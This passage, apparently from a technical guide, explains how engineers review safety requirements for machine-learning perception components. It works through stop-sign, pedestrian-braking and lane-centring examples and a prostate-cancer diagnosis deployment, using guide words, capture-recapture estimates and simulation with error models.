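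Pedestrian size is a demanding test because the team trained the model only on adults. The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team reserved the only child figure for verification.

### Checklists, perspectives and sentence templates

A checklist ensures that reviewers ask the same questions of every requirement. Some projects maintain a standard one, such as the *Requirement Inspection Checklist* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software. But a general checklist won't cover everything that matters for a trained model. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) point out in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS has no detailed criteria for assessing ML safety requirements. A team therefore has to write some of the questions itself.

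Reviewers should ask whether everyone agrees on what the model is meant to find. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. For the stop-sign detector, reviewers might ask whether a sign held up by a road worker counts, because if the requirement doesn't specify this, whoever labels the pictures will decide.

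Reviewers also check whether each metric has a single meaning. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, including correct decisions that no object is present. Borg and colleagues note that an object detector has no such correct rejections, since nobody can count all the places in an image where it rightly found no pedestrian. They therefore limit false detections per image instead of the false positive rate. However, their 93% requirement, which reuses a figure from AMLAS, refers to accuracy.

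Assigning each reviewer a perspective divides the work. A braking engineer reading SR1 would probably check whether 80 metres is far enough on a wet road, while a model developer would ask how to measure the 95%. If everyone reads from the same point of view, they may all check the distance and overlook the percentage.

Sentence templates can reveal missing information before the meeting. Shahbeigi and colleagues write component requirements with slots for the context, condition, metric, threshold, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of 0.90, fills only the metric and threshold slots. A reviewer can see at once that it leaves out how many frames the score must hold over and how certain the tester must be.

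Shahbeigi and colleagues based their template on FRET, a tool for writing requirements in restricted English. They describe FRET as designed for deterministic components. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends it to probabilities and applies it to an aircraft's perception system. One requirement is that, during automatic take-off, the system must detect an intrusion on the runway at the next time point with a probability above 0.99. This wording specifies how soon the system must detect the intrusion, which a detection rate alone does not. Reviewers must still judge whether 0.99 is high enough.

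### Guide words

A checklist mostly helps reviewers find problems that its writers anticipated. To find others, reviewers can use guide words, a technique from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers developed for chemical plants. Reviewers combine each output of a component with words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", then ask what would happen in each case and whether a requirement prevents it. The University of York's *Research papers* list includes a 2022 adaptation of HAZOP by Qi and colleagues for systems with learned components.

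The table applies four guide words to the stop-sign detector.

| Guide word | Possible error | What MLR1 and MLR2 do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The detector reports no sign where there is one | Limit it on average, through recall |
| More | It reports more signs than there are | Limit it on average, through precision on the test pictures |
| Late | It first reports the sign when the car is too close to stop, or takes too long to process the image | Nothing |
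| Other than | It reports a give-way sign, or puts the stop sign in the wrong place | Count it as an error if the label is wrong or the boxes overlap too little, but set no limit in metres |

"Late" exposes the largest gap, since neither requirement mentions time. SMIRK addresses this with a separate requirement that the model process at least 10 images a second in the simulator. In a real car, the speed also depends on the hardware, so engineers would have to test it again after integration.

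Guide words can also help reviewers separate errors that a score counts as the same. For example, precision counts all false detections of a lane marking equally, but Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The model may report a marking where none exists, mistake a feature closer to the car for the real marking, or mistake a feature farther away for it. They regard the first two, along with missing a real marking, as the most dangerous because these errors can lead the car out of its lane.

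Failure mode and effects analysis is an alternative that starts from the ways each part or step can fail. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) describes an open-source version for machine learning and reports on its use. Either analysis gives the reviewers a list of failures to compare with the requirements.

### Tracing requirements upward and downward

A reviewer traces a requirement upward by finding the higher-level requirement it serves and checking that the numbers in the two are consistent. SMIRK's model must identify a pedestrian whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds, and most of its performance requirements apply within 80 metres. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in 4 seconds, so the 80-metre range appears to match the 4-second threshold.

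SMIRK's operating conditions allow a pedestrian to run towards the car at almost 15 km/h. If the car is travelling at 70 km/h, the distance between them shrinks by 94 metres in 4 seconds, but the performance requirements cover only the last 80 metres. This is probably harmless, because a car braking hard from 70 km/h on dry asphalt stops well within 80 metres. The reviewers should still record the mismatch and their reason for accepting it, since a later version of the system might operate on wet roads.

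Tracing downward means checking that the lower-level requirements together deliver the higher one, and it can continue to the data. Borg and colleagues include a table that links the requirements on the model to the data requirements that support them. Two of the model requirements have no link. One sets the minimum processing speed. The other states that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the model may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. This limits clustered misses, which MLR1 does not cover, although the remaining 1% of sequences could all show the same few pedestrians. Testers can check this requirement only on consecutive images. SMIRK's simulator produces these, but no data requirement specifies them, so a team that later switched to single photographs could no longer run the test.

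The same table links all four robustness requirements to one set of seven data requirements. The robustness requirement on pedestrian size is not linked to the requirement that ages be fairly represented, although children are the most obvious small pedestrians. A completed table can therefore look thorough without showing that the data are sufficient. Shahbeigi and Hawkins argue more generally that engineers must explain why the lower-level requirements are adequate, as well as linking them to the level above.

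Reviewers have few established derivations of ML safety requirements to compare with. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that even aviation's performance standards for specific functions do not account for machine learning, and that an earlier survey of ML safety requirements did not specifically address deriving them from a system's safety objectives.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

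A review team needs to know how many defects it missed. Borg and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method biologists devised to count animals, to estimate how much work remained after the individual readings. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. A defect that two reviewers find independently corresponds to a marked animal caught again.

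Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all defects, then 10 is half of the total, so there are about 20. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain undetected.

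Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, present such estimates as a more objective basis for deciding whether to continue an inspection. But the estimate is unstable with so few defects. If the reviewers had 5 defects in common, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 still undetected. If they had 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 2 undetected.

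The formula also assumes that the document doesn't change between the two readings, that the reviewers work independently, and that a given reviewer is equally likely to find any defect. Someone must recognise when two differently worded comments describe the same defect.

These assumptions fail when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the specification contains 30 defects, but 10 of them concern errors that cluster in time, which neither reviewer has thought about. One reviewer may still find 12 defects and the other 10, with 6 in common. The estimate would be 4 remaining defects, when 14 remain. Two model developers with the same training could easily produce this result, and their close agreement would make the review look better than it was.

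Assigning reviewers different perspectives causes the opposite error. If one reviewer concentrates on metrics and the other on road conditions, they will share few findings even if both are thorough. With an overlap of 2, the formula would give 60 defects. The SMIRK team used both assigned perspectives and capture-recapture, but Borg and colleagues do not say how they allowed for this error or what the estimate was.

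More complex models relax some of the assumptions, but none can count defects that every reviewer is bound to miss. El Emam and Laitenberger also found little research on how well the method works with only two reviewers. A high estimate is a good reason to inspect again, but a low one is only weak evidence that the requirements are sound. The estimates also don't measure severity, since an unclear word and an unsafe threshold each count as one defect.

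### Reviewing the lane-centring requirements

The case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues is a good exercise for a reviewer because it gives numbers at every level. In it, a car drives along a US highway at 31 metres per second (112 km/h). A trained model finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

| Label | Applies to | Requirement |
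|---|---|---|
| S-SR001 | Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10 in a billion per hour |
| P-SR001 | Perception | Do not let the error in sideways position exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| P-SR002 | Perception | Do not extrapolate from earlier detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
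| ML-SR001 | Model | Reach a classification accuracy of at least 0.889 |
| ML-SR002 | Model | Reach a recall above 0.910 |
| ML-SR003 | Model | Reach a precision above 0.995 |
| ML-SR004 | Model | Keep the average mean squared error of correctly detected markings below 0.66 metres |

The upper part of the chain is plausible. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side of a centred car. The car would therefore stay in the lane with an error of 0.66 metres. Other figures in the paper imply 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

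The accuracy requirement is harder to follow. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, so they let the probability of failure grow by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. They require the probability of failing throughout 143 frames to stay below 6 in 10 billion. They calculate that the error rate can therefore be at most 0.027 per frame, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, which permits four times as many errors.

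They say they balanced the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" to arrive at a practical lower bound. This may be justified, but 0.889 does not follow from the derivation. To make up the difference, the rest of the car would have to correct about three in four of the model's errors. The tracker can bridge short gaps by extrapolating, but that helps more with missing markings than with false ones. The paper doesn't quantify what any mitigation contributes. Also, if the offline results came from the model under development, the team may have fitted the requirement to the model.

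A reviewer shouldn't simply insist on 0.973 either. The paper gives no equation, but multiplying the 143 growing probabilities reproduces the figure of 0.027. In that calculation, the probability of failure in a single frame exceeds 1 from the 76th frame on, which is impossible. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumption about successive frames.

| Assumption about errors in successive frames | Highest error rate per frame | Lowest accuracy |
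|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probability grows by a factor of 1.05, but never exceeds 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Probability grows by a factor of 1.05 without limit | 0.027 | 0.973 |

Under the corrected version of the growth model, an accuracy of 0.889 would be more than enough. But the paper doesn't show that 1.05 is the right factor, and a slightly larger factor would require a higher accuracy. The team would have to measure how long errors last in real driving. If some road surface makes the model fail in every frame, no average accuracy is sufficient. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise this and require developers to eliminate such systematic failures.

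Reviewers also need to check what period the probability covers. The limit in P-SR001 is per hour, and an hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames. If 6 in 10 billion is the limit for one run, the hourly probability could be about 1.5 in a million, about 300 times the P-SR001 limit.

The recall and precision requirements do not enforce the stricter error rate of 0.027, although Shahbeigi and colleagues derived them from it. For example, if 950 of 1,000 frames contain a lane marking, a model that finds 865 of the markings and reports 4 false ones has a recall of 0.911, a precision of 0.995 and an accuracy of 0.911. It meets all three requirements but makes 89 errors, where a rate of 0.027 would allow only 27. The derivation is also inconsistent. A separate limit of 94 consecutive frames without a detection gives a maximum rate of 0.798, which was calculated by treating the frames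 as independent.

Shahbeigi and colleagues cite lack of space and defer the full derivations to a follow-up paper. The University of York's publication list, with entries up to May 2026, contains no matching title. Until the derivations appear, a review would have to record the accuracy requirement as unjustified, which is different from finding it unsafe.

ML-SR004 has a clearer fault. Shahbeigi and colleagues chose mean squared error because it penalises large deviations, and they set the limit at 0.66 to match the 0.66 metres in P-SR001. But mean squared error is in square metres here, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the P-SR001 limit. A model that placed both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every frame would have a mean squared error of 0.64, so it would meet ML-SR004 while continuously breaking P-SR001.

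Correcting the units would not be enough, because a limit on the average error still allows a long run of large errors. Suppose the limit were 0.44 square metres (0.66 squared). In a test of 2,000 frames, the model could place the markings 2 metres off in 200 consecutive frames and perfectly in the rest. Its mean squared error would be 0.40, so it would pass, but the car could leave its lane during those two seconds. A better requirement would limit the number of consecutive frames in which the position error exceeds 0.66 metres, and testers could check it directly on recorded video.

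## What expert review finds and what it misses

A patient reader of the lane-centring requirements can find the units error in ML-SR004. It is harder to know how many such defects a typical review team finds. To study this, researchers have had several teams inspect the same specifications.

### Experiments on requirements inspection

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested three ways of reading a specification. They divided 48 graduate students in computer science into sixteen teams of three, and each team inspected two requirements documents. Some reviewers searched however they liked (ad hoc reading), and others worked from a checklist. The rest each followed a set procedure for finding one class of fault. The researchers called these procedures scenarios, but they are unrelated to operational scenarios.

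The reviewers who followed set procedures found the most faults. They were better at finding the class of fault they were looking for and no worse at finding others. Checklists worked no better than ad hoc reading. Team meetings brought no overall gain, because the new faults found there were offset by faults that individual reviewers had found but never reported to the group.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers, because students may not inspect documents the way engineers do. Almost all the statistical tests gave the same result. But later comparisons of similar reading methods, mostly with students, have had mixed results, so the advantage of set procedures is less certain than these two experiments suggest.

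The team that inspected the requirements for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, used a checklist, assigned each reviewer a perspective, and held a meeting. On this evidence, the perspectives probably helped most. For the stop-sign detector, one reviewer could follow a single sign from frame to frame and look for dangerous runs of misses, while another could convert every limit on overlap into metres. If reviewers hand in their written lists of faults before the meeting, the team will still have a record of those that nobody mentions there.

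All of this concerns conventional software, but many defects in ML safety requirements are of the same kind, such as a missing condition or two contradictory figures. There is no obvious reason why reviewers would find these less often in requirements for a trained model. However, an experimenter can only count faults that somebody has already recognised. Whether a mean average precision of 0.90 is high enough depends on how a future model will behave on the road, and reviewers cannot determine that by any reading procedure.

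### What experts know and what they can only estimate

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several disciplines on how well experts estimate the risk of major accidents. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only for well-understood local causal mechanisms. For example, a braking engineer can apply a few physical laws to estimate that a car needs 60 metres to stop on a wet road. There is much less reason to believe the same engineer's estimate that the car will miss fewer than ten stop signs in a million.

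Part of the problem is a lack of feedback. People become expert at prediction by learning how their predictions turned out, but the failure rates in safety standards are often too low to measure, so an engineer can approve them for decades without finding out whether the approvals were right. Rae and Alexander describe these approvals as, in practice, endorsements of a design and the process behind it, even when they are stated as a probability.

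Rae and Alexander cite an experiment in which insurance underwriters estimated death rates, a subject on which they saw data at work, and did only slightly better than lay people. When nobody knows the answer until after the estimate, experts lose this advantage and tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. Rae and Alexander also cite a review of eight other studies that compared the two groups. None of these studies measured whether the experts' risk estimates were accurate, but the experts often disagreed with each other, so they can't all have been right.

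Most of this research concerns the probability of rare accidents, which is only part of what a requirements review covers. The research suggests asking reviewers about mechanisms and measuring rates separately. For example, a reviewer can explain why a detector that misses a faded sign once will probably miss it again in the next frame. The reviewer can't say how often this happens, so the useful result would be an instruction to measure how many frames in a row the detector misses.

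The way a team presents its requirements also affects reviewers' answers. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Reviewers who read "0.90" may suggest 0.88 or 0.92 when a calculation from the braking distance would give a very different figure. Rae and Alexander report that asking for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate reduces this effect. Experts also give more weight to whatever the document describes in detail. MLR2 has four levels each of rain and fog but does not mention speed, so its reviewers may spend their time on the weather. Letting reviewers look for relevant information themselves helps counter this.

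### Several experts and one shared assumption

If a team does need a number from its experts, averaging their estimates is usually better than picking one expert. Suppose three reviewers estimate that the car will stop too late for 2,000, 10,000 and 30,000 signs in a million, and the true figure is 12,000. Their errors average 10,000, but the mean of their estimates is 14,000, which is off by only 2,000 because the overestimate and the underestimates partly cancel out. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions, such as Bayesian networks or fuzzy logic, forecast risk more accurately.

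Averaging reviewers' estimates doesn't help when they all err in the same direction. If all three reviewers assume that misses are independent, they might answer 4, 7 and 13 in a million, with a mean of 8. If the misses fall on the same few signs, the true figure could be 50,000 in a million. The reviewers would agree closely because they shared an assumption, and their agreement would make the estimate look reliable.

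Reviewers may share the assumption that a more accurate model is a safer one. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes discussions of AMLAS with two healthcare manufacturers, in three one-hour workshops each. One company's model helps radiologists to read mammograms, and the other's identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Neither company explicitly derived its model's requirements from the wider system's safety requirements, and both judged safety mostly by performance metrics. The mammogram company said it was difficult to separate improved performance from improved safety.

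The second company required its model to have an area under the curve above 0.80, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who will need unplanned care than to one who won't. It also wanted no false negatives associated with extreme events such as death. Meeting the first requirement does little to ensure the second, since a model can rank most patients well and still give a low score to someone who later dies. A reviewer from outside the company might be more likely to ask how the two are connected. Both companies had employees among the paper's authors, and two companies are too few to show how common the practice is.

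Discussion can correct a shared mistake if one of the reviewers can prove it wrong. For example, once a reviewer has shown the calculation that reveals the units error in ML-SR004, the others can check it. There is no such proof for a threshold. Rae and Alexander note that groups tend to work towards consensus and may adopt the most confident or authoritative opinion. In a requirements review, that may well come from the specification's author, who knows the document best and has already decided that it is sound.

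### Hazards that reviewers can find early

Tests start from a requirement, so they are a poor way of finding one that is missing. Reviewers can compare the requirements with what they know of the world, as SMIRK's reviewers did when they added requirements on pedestrians' size and appearance. Paterson and colleagues describe a similar effort for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, model developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatment scenarios and worked out how the model's outputs could contribute to them. A review needs only documents and the right people, so it can start before anyone has collected data or built a simulator.

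Domain experts can also judge how serious an error is. This was important in a hazard analysis of the Paige Prostate Suite, a commercial system that helps pathologists find and grade prostate cancer in digital images of biopsy slides. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's use at one of three English hospital trusts in a study of the system. For each slide, the software shows whether it has found suspicious tissue. If it has, it marks the most suspicious spot, overlays a map of all the suspicious tissue and suggests a grade. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

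The hospital's team rated the severity of late output as negligible, because pathologists can report the case without the software. A software engineer would probably have rated it as serious. Missing cancer on one slide is also less serious if the software flags cancer on other slides from the same patient. A reviewer who didn't know this could easily mistake the error rate per slide for an error rate per patient.

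However, this protection may be weaker than it seems from the number of slides. The hospital cuts three sections from each block of tissue and puts them on two slides. Since both slides show tissue from the same block, a cancer that the model misses on one may also be hard for it to find on the other. As with a faded stop sign that appears in many frames, the extra images help less if the model's errors on them are correlated.

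### What deployment revealed about the prostate-cancer system

The team had clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds. It went through the diagnostic workflow step by step and applied guide words to the software's output. The team identified eight hazards, rated them, and then compared them with the manufacturer's hazard log from development.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Overall risk | Compared with development |
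|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: cancer missed on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | Risk unchanged, extra control |
| H2: benign slide flagged as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate | Risk unchanged, extra control |
| H3: marked spot is benign, though the slide contains cancer | Low | Negligible | Minor | Risk reduced |
| H4: map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor | More refined definition |
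| H5: map includes benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More refined definition |
| H6: map marks only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More refined definition |
| H7: grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More refined definition |
| H8: output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Risk unchanged |

Paterson and colleagues cite this case as one where hazardous conditions emerged, such as H4, that nobody had identified during design. Jia and colleagues make a weaker claim, that H4 to H7 are more refined definitions of a general hazard already in the development log, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably arose because Paterson and colleagues summarised the case in a sentence.

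The weaker claim still matters because a general entry in a hazard log gives an engineer little to test, whereas H4 leads directly to a limit on how much of a tumour the map may leave out. Part of the change also came from the product, since the version approved in the United States had no tissue map and its reviewers could not have listed errors in one.

The clearest example of a problem specific to deployment came from the hospital's rule that the software must not have direct access to patients' identities. The hospital's computer systems therefore had to remove the identities before sending slides to the software and match the results to patients afterwards. A mismatch could attach one patient's result to another patient, which gave H1 and H2 an additional possible cause. The hospital introduced a unique link for each patient to prevent this. A design review at the manufacturer could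 hardly have found the hazard without knowing the hospital's rule and its computer systems, which differed at each of the three trusts.

Reviewers can also easily overlook interactions between components. The detection model passes only the slides it flags as suspicious to the grading model. For one patient, it wrongly flagged a benign slide, and the grading model assigned a cancer grade to it. The patient had cancer elsewhere, so the error did not change the overall diagnosis. But a reviewer who checked each model's requirements separately might not ask what the grading model does with a benign slide it receives by mistake.

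Some of the model's errors have causes that a person would probably not think of. If tissue samples lie very close together on a slide, the model may fail to separate them and mark too much tissue. If samples are fragmented, it may mark too little. A pathologist who has only read the specification has little reason to expect either error, because neither arrangement would confuse a person in the same way. To anticipate these errors, reviewers need examples of actual mistakes made by the model, or at least by an earlier version.

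People's behaviour can change too. In an earlier study without the tissue map, a pathologist correctly identified a slide as cancerous. The software also classified the slide as cancerous but marked a benign spot, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. The team now rates this hazard, H3, as negligible, because the map shows the other suspicious areas and pathologists in the study still found the cancer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this rating reflects a limited period of observation. A review at a single point in time cannot establish whether pathologists will gradually stop searching the rest of the slide. If they do, the severity rating would have to go up.

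### How far to trust the ratings

In its risk ratings, the team defined low probability as "unlikely to happen, rare, remote" and medium as "can happen but not frequently". For a hazard of significant severity, low probability gives a moderate overall risk, which the hospital may accept if the benefits outweigh it, while medium probability gives a major risk, which the hospital must reduce. Whether H1, a missed cancer, needed further controls therefore depended on which of two vague phrases the team thought fit better. Rae and Alexander warn that people interpret such phrases very differently, so even unanimous ratings may hide disagreement.

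The ratings are also inconsistent about the role of pathologists. Jia and colleagues say the ratings describe the risk before clinicians intervene. Yet late output is rated negligible because pathologists can work without the software, and a misplaced spot is rated negligible partly because pathologists look beyond the spot. An outside reviewer could have asked the team to rate every hazard twice, once assuming an attentive pathologist and once assuming one who trusts the software too much.

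A reviewer might also have questioned the team's decision that the guide word "early" had no practical meaning for the software's output. The workflow the team analysed lets pathologists see the software's result while they are still examining the slide, but the US approval for the detection model covers only second-read use, in which the pathologist makes a judgement first. Seeing the result earlier could anchor that judgement, so considering "early" might have led the team to identify a ninth hazard.

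Bryant, Aning and colleagues have since published the results of the wider study in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. The study covered 1,613 cases at three specialist centres, and pathologists used the software for 1,049 of them. When pathologists judged a case first and then saw the output, they changed the diagnosis or grade group for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). Five of these changes could have affected treatment. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the findings as evidence for wider use.

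These figures measure how the software and the pathologists performed together. They don't test the hazard ratings, which would require counts of how often each hazard occurred and how often it misled someone. The second-read arrangement makes that check easier, because there is a record of what the pathologist thought before seeing the output.

### What makes a review credible

An assessor first needs to know whether the reviewers were competent to answer the questions they were given, and a job title is weak evidence of that. For the prostate system, pathologists could judge the clinical effect of a wrong grade, but the team needed a hospital IT manager to help identify failures in slide transfer. A review record should therefore list who assessed each requirement and their relevant experience.

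A team can also test its reviewers on questions with known answers. For example, it could ask them how many signs an existing detector missed on a recorded night drive, then show them the answer. Rae and Alexander report that practice with feedback can reduce systematic errors and overconfidence. They also describe a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on such test questions. After 25 years, researchers still disagree about whether those experts also do better on the questions that matter.

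A competent reviewer must also be independent. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets levels of independence for the people who confirm that important safety documents are adequate. Level I0 recommends a review and I1 requires one, in both cases by someone other than the document's author. At I2, the reviewer must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior. At I3, the reviewer must come from a different department or organisation that is independent in its management, resources and authority to release the product. The standard requires I3 for the hazard analysis and risk assessment. For many other documents, the level rises with the risk.

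Independent reviewers may know less about a system than its manufacturer does. Two of the people who wrote the prostate safety case worked for Paige, the manufacturer. They could explain how the software failed, but the manufacturer also had an interest in the ratings. One solution is to let insiders write the analysis and ask outsiders to challenge it. The outsiders would need access to the model's test results and known failures, since otherwise they could only comment on the wording.

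The record should also include the reasons for each judgement and any unresolved disagreement. For example, it could state that the experts accepted 95% on the assumption that no sign causes more than two misses in its 40 frames, and that one reviewer doubted this for faded signs. The team could then test the assumption and would know what to reconsider if the decision component changed. If the record said only that the experts accepted 95%, a later engineer would have nothing to check. Rae and Alexander recommend making sure that groups hear minority views and that members can revise their opinions after seeing new evidence. They also argue that strong disagreement among experts should make others less confident, even in the average of the experts' views.

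To measure agreement, reviewers have to record their judgements separately before they discuss them. Suppose two reviewers each assess 40 requirements. Both accept 32 and both reject 2, while each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. But since each accepts 35 of the 40, they would agree on an average of 31.25 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved. The result is (34 − 31.25) ÷ (40 − 31.25), or about 0.31, which is much less reassuring than 85%. Even a high kappa would show only that the reviewers were consistent, since two people with the same wrong assumption can agree perfectly.

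The same caution applies to a language model used as an additional reviewer. Following the approach of the inspection experiments, a team can test the model by giving it specifications with known defects and comparing its correct findings and false alarms with those of people reading the same documents. Several runs of one model shouldn't count as several independent reviewers, because they may all overlook the same defect. Capture-recapture estimates based on such runs could therefore make a specification look almost free of defects when it isn't.

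## Simulating a system that only just meets its requirements

Reviewers can explain why missing several frames in a row is dangerous, but they can't reliably estimate how often it would make a car run a stop sign. Engineers can estimate this by simulating the car with a surrogate in place of the detector. The surrogate should make as many errors as the written requirement allows, just as a structural engineer calculates with the weakest steel the specification accepts rather than the steel actually delivered.

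A simulation that uses a trained detector could miss a threshold that is set too low, because the detector may do better than the requirement. If it finds the sign in 99% of frames and its misses are independent, the car from the earlier calculation brakes too late for about 2 signs in a billion. If the requirement allows 80%, a later model that only just meets it would raise this to about 7 million in a billion.

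### The procedure

The simulation repeats the first four steps below for every frame and takes the last one at the end of each run.

1. Read the true state of the simulated world, such as the position of every stop sign near the car.
2. Add errors up to the permitted limits by deleting signs, inventing others and moving the rest.
3. Pass the altered list to the car's real planning and control software, in the format that the detector would use.
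4. Let the car respond and move, so that the next frame depends on what it did.
5. Check the outcome against the system safety requirement. For the stop-sign detector, this means checking whether the car stopped at the line.

The simulation has to combine the errors permitted by SR1, SR2 and SR3. A detector may find every sign but place each one 1.2 metres too far away, so the car stops 1.2 metres late. A late detection on the same approach would add to the overshoot, and a simulation that tested the two limits separately would not show the combined overshoot.

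Engineers should first run every scenario without perception errors. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected a driving simulator to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and bypassed Apollo's own perception. In one scenario, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. Apollo failed to handle this safely even when it received the pedestrian's exact position, so no requirement on the detector could have made the car safe.

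The procedure doesn't need realistic camera images, because the surrogate works with a list of objects. It therefore takes much less effort than simulating the sensors, and a team can use it before training a model. The stop-sign arithmetic takes even less effort, but it assumes that the car keeps braking once it has started. Real software might release the brakes if the sign disappears from the next few frames, and running that software is the surest way to find out whether it does.

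### Choosing an error model

The requirement sets the number of errors, and the engineer has to choose a rule for when they occur, called an error model. The simplest error model gives every frame the same independent chance of a miss.

A Markov model makes the chance of a miss depend on the previous frame. For example, the detector might have an 80% chance of missing the sign if it missed it in the previous frame, but only about a 1% chance if it found it. Such a detector still finds the sign in 95% of frames, but its misses come in runs that last five frames on average.

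The error rate in an error model can also depend on conditions such as distance and lighting. Distant signs look smaller, so misses may be concentrated in the first 15 frames, the only ones that allow the car to brake in time. In the earlier example, one sign in ten appeared at night, and the detector found 59% of those, compared with 99% of signs by day.

The table applies these models to the same car, which brakes after three consecutive detections and needs 50 metres to stop. The detection rate is 95% in every row.

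| Error model | Signs per million for which the car brakes too late |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 7 |
| Markov model, runs of 2 misses on average | 160 |
| Independent misses, all in the 15 most distant frames | 990 |
| Markov model, runs of 5 misses on average | 5,800 |
| Independent misses, at different rates by day and night | 16,000 |
| Markov model, runs of 10 misses on average | 18,000 |
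| Every frame of 1 sign in 20 | 50,000 |

The model with independent misses gives by far the most favourable result and is also the easiest to program. A team that used only this model could conclude that SR1 was adequate, even though a modest amount of memory in the misses makes the car fail hundreds of times as often.

Recorded data can help a team choose among the models. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted an error model to Apollo's perception software by running it on 1,000 recorded street scenes of 20 seconds each. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre-wide rings, and distinguished four levels of visibility. They gave each combination its own Markov model for missed objects and distribution of position errors. Where a zone had little data, they estimated its values partly from neighbouring zones.

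They fitted separate models for a camera alone, lidar alone and all the sensors together, and ran each 500 times in three scenarios. With the camera model, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs and within a metre of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6%. It never came that close with the other two models. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not predict the collision. All three models would have scored about the same against a requirement on the detection rate alone.

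A model fitted this way describes one perception system, which may perform better or worse than required. To test the requirement, a team could keep the fitted pattern and increase the errors to the permitted limit. It should also check how closely spaced the labels were. The scenes that Piazzoni and colleagues used have labels twice a second, and the stop-sign detector's 15 useful frames last only a second and a half, so a model fitted to those labels would be little help in judging whether misses cluster within that time.

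### The worst pattern that SR1 permits

Engineers can look for the most harmful arrangement of errors that SR1's wording allows, because data from existing detectors can't show what a future detector might do while still meeting the requirement.

Each approach to a sign has 40 frames, so a pooled rate of 95% allows an average of two misses per sign. If the detector misses every third frame in the first 15, it misses five frames and never makes three detections in a row within those 15. If this happens at 40% of signs and the detector finds the other 60% in every frame, it averages two misses per sign and meets SR1 exactly, but the car brakes too late for 400,000 signs in a million.

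In this pattern, the third detection in a row comes at frame 18, when the sign is 44 metres away. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so it crosses the line at about 25 km/h. A different pattern causes fewer but more serious failures. If the detector misses every third frame throughout the approach, a total of 13 misses, the car never brakes and passes the sign at 72 km/h. An allowance of two misses per sign on average lets this happen at about 15% of signs.

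Which pattern is worse depends on the harm the engineers want to prevent. A search for the worst case therefore needs to measure severity, such as the speed at the line, as well as count failures.

### Varying the threshold

Once the simulation works, a team can repeat it with different thresholds to find where the car begins to fail, and so derive the requirement as well as check it. The next table gives the results for three error models, again as the number of signs per million for which the car brakes too late.

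| Detection rate | Independent misses | Runs of 5 misses on average | Worst pattern permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Below 0.001 | 110 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 1,100 | 80,000 |
| 95% | 7 | 5,800 | 400,000 |
| 90% | 240 | 13,000 | 800,000 |

Suppose the system safety requirement allows 10 failures in a million. If misses are independent, a detection rate of 94.7% would be enough, so SR1 would look well chosen. The rate has to be about 99.99% if misses come in runs of five on average, and about 99.9999% under the worst pattern.

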